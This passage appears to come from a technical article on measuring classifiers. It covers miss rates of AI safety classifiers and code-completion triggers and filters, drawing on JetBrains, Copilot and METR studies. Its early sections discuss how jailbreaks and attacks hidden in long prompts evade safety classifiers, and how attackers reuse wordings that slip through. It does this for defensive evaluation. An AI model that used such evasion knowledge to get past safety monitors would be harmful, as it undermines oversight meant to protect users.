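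Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They still need to read some of the lowest-scoring exchanges, because a classifier can be confidently wrong, as GuardChain's was with unfamiliar attacks.

An operator can also run the second stage on a random 1% of cleared traffic and have people read what it flags. In this example, that adds 9,450 runs to the 55,000 escalations, or 17% more work for the second stage. Because people read only the flagged items, the sample can be much larger than if they had to read all of it, but this method can't find attacks that both stages miss.

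### How many positives a test needs

A classifier that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its miss rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of catching all 300 harmful exchanges in a random sample. Zero misses in 300 therefore puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate at about 1%. In general, when there are no misses, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of harmful exchanges in the sample.

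| Positives tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Only positive examples can be used to estimate a classifier's false negative rate. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample has to contain about 3 million exchanges to include 300 harmful ones, so safety teams rely on collections of known attacks. For code completion, 3,000 generations are enough to include about 300 accepted ones, because users accept about one in ten.

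An operator needs more than a few hundred useful suggestions to check whether a filter meets a 10% limit on false negatives. Measuring a 10% false-negative rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 useful suggestions, and to within 1 point takes about 3,500. JetBrains' Kotlin test set with code has about 1,750, which gives a margin of about 1.4 points.

That margin is too narrow, because the 1,750 suggestions come from only 98 people, or about 18 each. If a filter wrongly blocks one suggestion for a programmer with unusual habits, it is more likely to block others for the same person. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between one person's errors would reduce the effective sample to about 950 independent suggestions and widen the margin to 1.9 points. De Moor and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis of live tests by resampling whole users instead of single suggestions, and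 the same method works for replay.

If someone builds a collection of 300 attack prompts by putting 30 questions into ten templates, a classifier that recognises the templates may catch all 300. That result would be little evidence that the classifier can catch prompts built from an eleventh template.

### Attackers who don't stay inside the test set

A fixed collection of harmful examples measures performance only on attacks like those it contains. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those hidden in very long prompts. The data for choosing its threshold contained only short prompts, so the team could not have used it to measure the higher miss rate.

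The team found the problem because it deliberately made its test data different from the data used for training and setting thresholds. For example, the ordinary prompts in the final test were all about coding, while none of those used to set thresholds were. Testing this way is a better guide to performance on new traffic than a random split, but someone still has to think of each difference in advance.

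People who want harmful answers also look for whatever the classifier misses. In Kramár and colleagues' test of known jailbreaks, 15 of the 16 classifiers missed more than 2% of the jailbreaks, and the other one wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. An attacker who finds a wording the classifier misses can reuse and share it, so even if a classifier misses only 2% in testing, far more than 2% of real attacks can succeed. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

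An old test set is still useful for checking that a new version catches the attacks the previous one caught. To estimate how well the classifier resists new attacks, the operator needs people who can try an attack, see whether it worked, and try again.

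## What live tests of triggers and filters found

Companies also run A/B tests because replay can't show how people react to a new trigger or filter. These tests randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare how the two groups behave. In this section, a false negative is a useful suggestion that a trigger or filter blocks. An A/B test can't count false negatives individually, because users can't respond to suggestions they never see. But if a classifier blocks many useful suggestions, the group using it should accept less code than the other group.

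### JetBrains' filter

De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains tested the filter for cloud completion in three languages. The table gives relative changes, so with a 46.5% rise, an acceptance rate of 31% would become about 45%.

| | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Cancel rate (explicit dismissals ÷ shown suggestions) | −36.7% | −15.5%, not significant | −35.0%, not significant |
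| Ratio of completed code | −9.6%, not significant | −14.0%, not significant | −13.9%, not significant |

The rise in acceptance is statistically significant in all three languages, but the fall in the ratio of completed code isn't significant in any. If 30% of a programmer's characters had come from completion, a 9.6% fall would reduce that share to about 27%, so the programmer would type about three more of every hundred characters.

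These results don't show that the ratio of completed code held steady. If the 95% confidence intervals are roughly symmetrical and include zero, they must extend to falls of at least 19% in Java and 28% in Python and Kotlin. The ratio fell in all three tests, which would happen about one time in eight if the filter had no effect. Some loss is likely because a filter can only remove suggestions, and the team's replays had predicted a loss.

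JetBrains gave a more favorable account in a 2025 post, reporting that the filter raised acceptance by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the ratio of completed code stayed steady. The first two figures are close to the later results for Java and Kotlin. The claim about completed code may differ only in wording, because JetBrains could reasonably have described a 10% fall that wasn't significant as "steady". The post doesn't give group sizes, and its participants were early-access users, who try new versions before release. JetBrains also introduced the filter on its smaller, on-device model first, so the earlier tests may have involved a different generator.

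Larger groups would have given a clear result, but half the users in a test have to go without the filter, so a larger test leaves more people without it. The tests are also slow. In *Worth Accepting*, the person who led evaluation of the first Mellum model says each change had to wait for a scheduled release across several products, and a full cycle took weeks.

### More acceptance, less completed code

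The acceptance rate can rise while completed code falls because the filter removes many unwanted suggestions and a few useful ones. The number of suggestions shown equals the number accepted divided by the acceptance rate. If accepted suggestions in the Java test kept their average length and programmers wrote the same amount overall, the number accepted fell by 9.6%. Because the acceptance rate rose by 46.5%, the number shown then fell by 38% (0.904 ÷ 1.465 = 0.617). The same calculation gives falls of 35% in Python and 42% in Kotlin.

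The next table applies the Java figures to 1,000 suggestions with a starting acceptance rate of 31%.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 617 |
| Accepted | 310 | 280 |
| Not accepted | 690 | 337 |
| Acceptance rate | 31% | 45% |

The filter hides 353 unwanted suggestions and 30 useful ones, a ratio of about 12 to one. It is therefore worth having if losing a useful suggestion is less than about 12 times as bad as seeing an unwanted one. That ratio is an average over everything the filter hides, so a slightly looser filter could still be better.

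The cancel rate understates the improvement because there were also fewer suggestions to cancel. In Java, the number of explicit cancellations would have fallen by about 61% (to 0.633 × 0.617 = 0.39 of the original number).

This reasoning depends on the assumption about length. If the filter hid mainly long suggestions, programmers might have accepted as many suggestions as before, but shorter ones. In that case, the number of suggestions shown fell by 32%, and all of the lost code was due to the accepted suggestions being shorter. The number of acceptances per user would show which explanation is right.

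### JetBrains' trigger

JetBrains tested its trigger only in Kotlin, but on far more people, with 1,740 in one group and 1,771 in the other. Both groups had the filter, so the test measures what the trigger adds to the filter.

| | Change with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Generations | −13.8% |
| Acceptance rate | +2.7% |
| Cancel rate | −4.5% |
| Ratio of completed code | −2.4% |

The large model ran 13.8% less often, but users saw only about 5% fewer suggestions (0.976 ÷ 1.027 = 0.95). Many of the blocked generations would not have been shown anyway, because the filter would have hidden them or the programmer would have kept typing.

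The trade-off looks good for an operator who wants to save computation. At JetBrains' rates, 1,000 generations lead to about 96 acceptances without a filter and perhaps 83 with one. The trigger would prevent 138 of those generations and lose two acceptances, which is about 70 generations avoided for each useful suggestion lost.

De Moor and colleagues had chosen a threshold that blocks about 20% of requests, so they expected a larger drop in generations. They attribute the gap to users' reactions to the trigger, since a blocked request can lead to another as the programmer keeps typing. Suppose the group without the trigger makes 1,000 requests, and the group with it runs 862 generations. If those 862 are the 80% of requests that passed the trigger, that group made about 1,078 requests. The trigger blocked about 216 of these, and programmers made about 78 extra requests, roughly one for every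 three blocked.

Alternatively, the threshold may have blocked less than 20% of live requests. Counting how many requests reached this point in each group would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, 13.8% is a better guide to the saving in computation than the figure of around 20% in the paper's summary.

The paper is inconsistent about whether that saving is statistically significant. Its table puts an asterisk on results that aren't significant, and none of the trigger's results has one. But the text says the trigger "did not significantly reduce the number of generations". The authors may mean "significantly" in its everyday sense, since they then contrast the result with the 20% they expected.

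Alternatively, the table may be missing some asterisks. The trigger test had about 22 times as many Kotlin users as the filter test, so its margins of error should be about a fifth as wide. In the filter test, a 35.0% fall in the cancel rate wasn't significant, which implies a margin of at least 35 points. A fifth of that is 7 points, which is more than the trigger's 4.5% fall. The 2.4% fall in completed code fails the same check, though more narrowly. This isn't conclusive, because the trigger test may have run for longer or had less varied users.

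### Four triggers in a research plugin

De Moor and colleagues at Delft had already run a live trial of four triggers in 2024. It involved 34 developers and about 74,000 requests over two weeks. The plugin assigned one of the four triggers, or none, at the start of each coding session, so that its behaviour wouldn't change from one request to the next. A new session began after a gap of more than 30 minutes. In every session, a fixed rule also blocked requests with fewer than 10 characters of code around the cursor.

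| Trigger | Requests | Blocked | Accepted | Acceptance relative to no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,500 | 2.2% | 1.42% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 10,000 | 29.4% | 0.62% | 45% |
| CodeBERTa | 20,000 | 36.6% | 1.20% | 85% |
| JonBERTa-head | 15,000 | 34.4% | 1.44% | 101% |
| JonBERTa-attn | 13,000 | 39.4% | 1.03% | 72% |

Only JonBERTa-head matched the acceptance rate recorded when no trigger was used. Logistic regression had less than half that rate, although in the offline test it had blocked 65% of rejected suggestions and kept nearly all manual requests.

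A change in the plugin probably explains part of the fall. In the offline data, the character before the cursor often indicated that a request was manual. For the trial, the team let the plugin make automatic requests after any character, so that character became much less useful for identifying manual requests.

The paper leaves unclear whether the accepted percentages are shares of the suggestions shown or of all requests, and JonBERTa-head's result looks much better on the second reading. If they are shares of the suggestions shown, JonBERTa-head blocked a third of requests with about the same effect as blocking them at random, and programmers lost about 32% of the suggestions they would have accepted. If they are shares of all requests, programmers lost none of those suggestions, and the acceptance rate among the suggestions shown rose by about half. Logistic regression did worse than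 random blocking on either reading.

The acceptance counts are also small, at most about 60 for logistic regression and about 140 to 220 for JonBERTa-head. Even if every request were independent, JonBERTa-head's true acceptance rate could be about 20% higher or lower relative to no trigger. The real uncertainty is greater because a few heavy users could account for many of the acceptances. The paper reports no significance test.

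The team also compared each accepted suggestion with the code in the same place 30 seconds later, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Logistic regression scored highest, at 0.94, and the group with no trigger scored lowest, at 0.76. When the team averaged this score with relative acceptance, only JonBERTa-head scored higher than the group with no trigger. De Moor and colleagues concluded that their combined measure was imperfect, since they presumed that all four triggers should be better than none. The result could equally mean that three of the triggers made the tool worse.

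### A comparison without a control group

Al Awad and colleagues report a much larger improvement from their behaviour-based trigger. Before they switched it on, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the trigger blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%.

The trigger accounts for at most 10 of the 15.8 percentage points by which the acceptance rate for shown suggestions rose. Blocking requests can raise that rate, but it shouldn't raise the share of all requests that end in acceptance, and that share rose from 18.4% to 22.2%. At the old rate, 2,190 requests would have produced about 403 acceptances. If the trigger had lost none of them, the acceptance rate for the 1,422 shown suggestions would have been 28.4%, 10 points above the old rate.

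The rest could come from easier tasks or from growing familiarity with the plugin, which was new to most of the nine regular users. Fewer interruptions may also have made people more willing to accept what they saw, which would be a real benefit of the trigger. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. The paper's significance test (*p* below 10⁻²⁶) doesn't help, because it treats the suggestions as independent and checks only whether the two rates differ.

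### Copilot's live tests

In live tests, a simple rule rather than a learned filter came closest to reducing unwanted suggestions without a downside. In Copilot, a suggestion that the programmer had ignored could reappear in a different form after the cursor moved. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes an A/B test of a rule that prevents this, in which both groups used the same model.

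| | Change with the rule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions per user | −22.4% | −31.3% to −13.5% |
| Accepted suggestions per user | −1.5% | −7.4% to +4.4% |
| Accepted characters still there after 5 minutes | +2.0% | −4.0% to +8.1% |
| Time until a suggestion appears | +4.3% | +3.1% to +5.4% |

The fall in dismissals is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the interval for accepted suggestions includes a 7% loss, and the Copilot team warns that a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. Even so, an ignored suggestion is a good candidate for blocking because the programmer has already seen it once, whereas a learned filter usually has to judge a suggestion that nobody has seen.

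Changes to the editor also altered the test results for a new model. By itself, Copilot's model for completions and other edits increased dismissals by 12.2% compared with the pair of models it replaced. In a second test, the team combined it with four changes to the editor, including the rule against repeats, and dismissals fell by 10.1%, though that decrease is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures in the test.

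GitHub has also published results for three 2025 versions of its next-edit model, which suggests edits near the cursor. These models learn when not to make a suggestion, so there is no separate filter. The last column is the product of the first two changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
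| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The May and November models made fewer suggestions with little or no loss of accepted ones, much like Cursor's retrained Tab model. JetBrains' filter probably lost more accepted suggestions. A retrained generator can make up for the suggestions it withholds by improving the others, whereas a filter can only choose among the suggestions it receives. GitHub doesn't report group sizes or confidence intervals, so the 4% fall may be noise.

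Offline scores are an uncertain guide to live results, so live tests remain necessary. The Copilot team compared the two for 20 candidate models, and none of the correlations it highlights stayed significant after correction. Each correlation rests on only 8 to 10 tests, so the comparison could easily have missed a useful relationship. It is still a warning that models with higher total scores on a set of simulated editing sessions tended to show more suggestions, but users also dismissed more of them.

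### Long-term productivity

None of these tests measured whether programmers got more done. The Delft trial lasted two weeks, and the Copilot tests 5 to 14 days. Copilot's longest-term measures are the characters that remain after five minutes and the share of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days.

A filter can save time by preventing interruptions, but it can also slow programmers down by withholding useful code. The ratio of completed code reflects the time lost and the cancel rate reflects part of the time saved, but there is no way to convert one measure into the other. A programmer whose ratio falls by 10% could therefore be working faster or slower. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains acknowledge that their measures mainly track how productive people feel, and they ask what period a better measure should cover.

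They cite a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as a reason not to trust that feeling. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task that experienced open-source developers planned to do. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up whose results no longer support a slowdown. For ten of the original developers, METR estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For 47 new developers, the estimate is 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks developers probably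 gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Neither study varied a trigger or a filter, but they suggest how hard it would be to measure the effect of one this way. The estimate for the new developers, based on several hundred tasks, has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A filter might change the time a task takes by only 1% or 2%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take 144 times as many tasks, or roughly 100,000.

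Giving everyone the same task removes some of the variation and prevents people from holding back tasks. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used this design. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two AI models. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, but a company choosing between two filter settings doesn't need one. It could give the same programming task to one group under each setting and compare how long they took.

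Editor logs can cover a much longer period. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 400 users of JetBrains' AI assistant and 400 non-users for two years. The AI users wrote far more code but also deleted far more. These developers chose whether to use AI, so the difference may partly reflect how the two groups already worked. By randomly assigning filter settings and collecting the same kind of logs for months, JetBrains could find out whether developers keep the extra code that a looser filter lets through.

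Code that survives still has to pass review before anyone can use it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. If code completion has a similar bottleneck, a filter that cuts the code from completions by a tenth may reduce finished software by much less.
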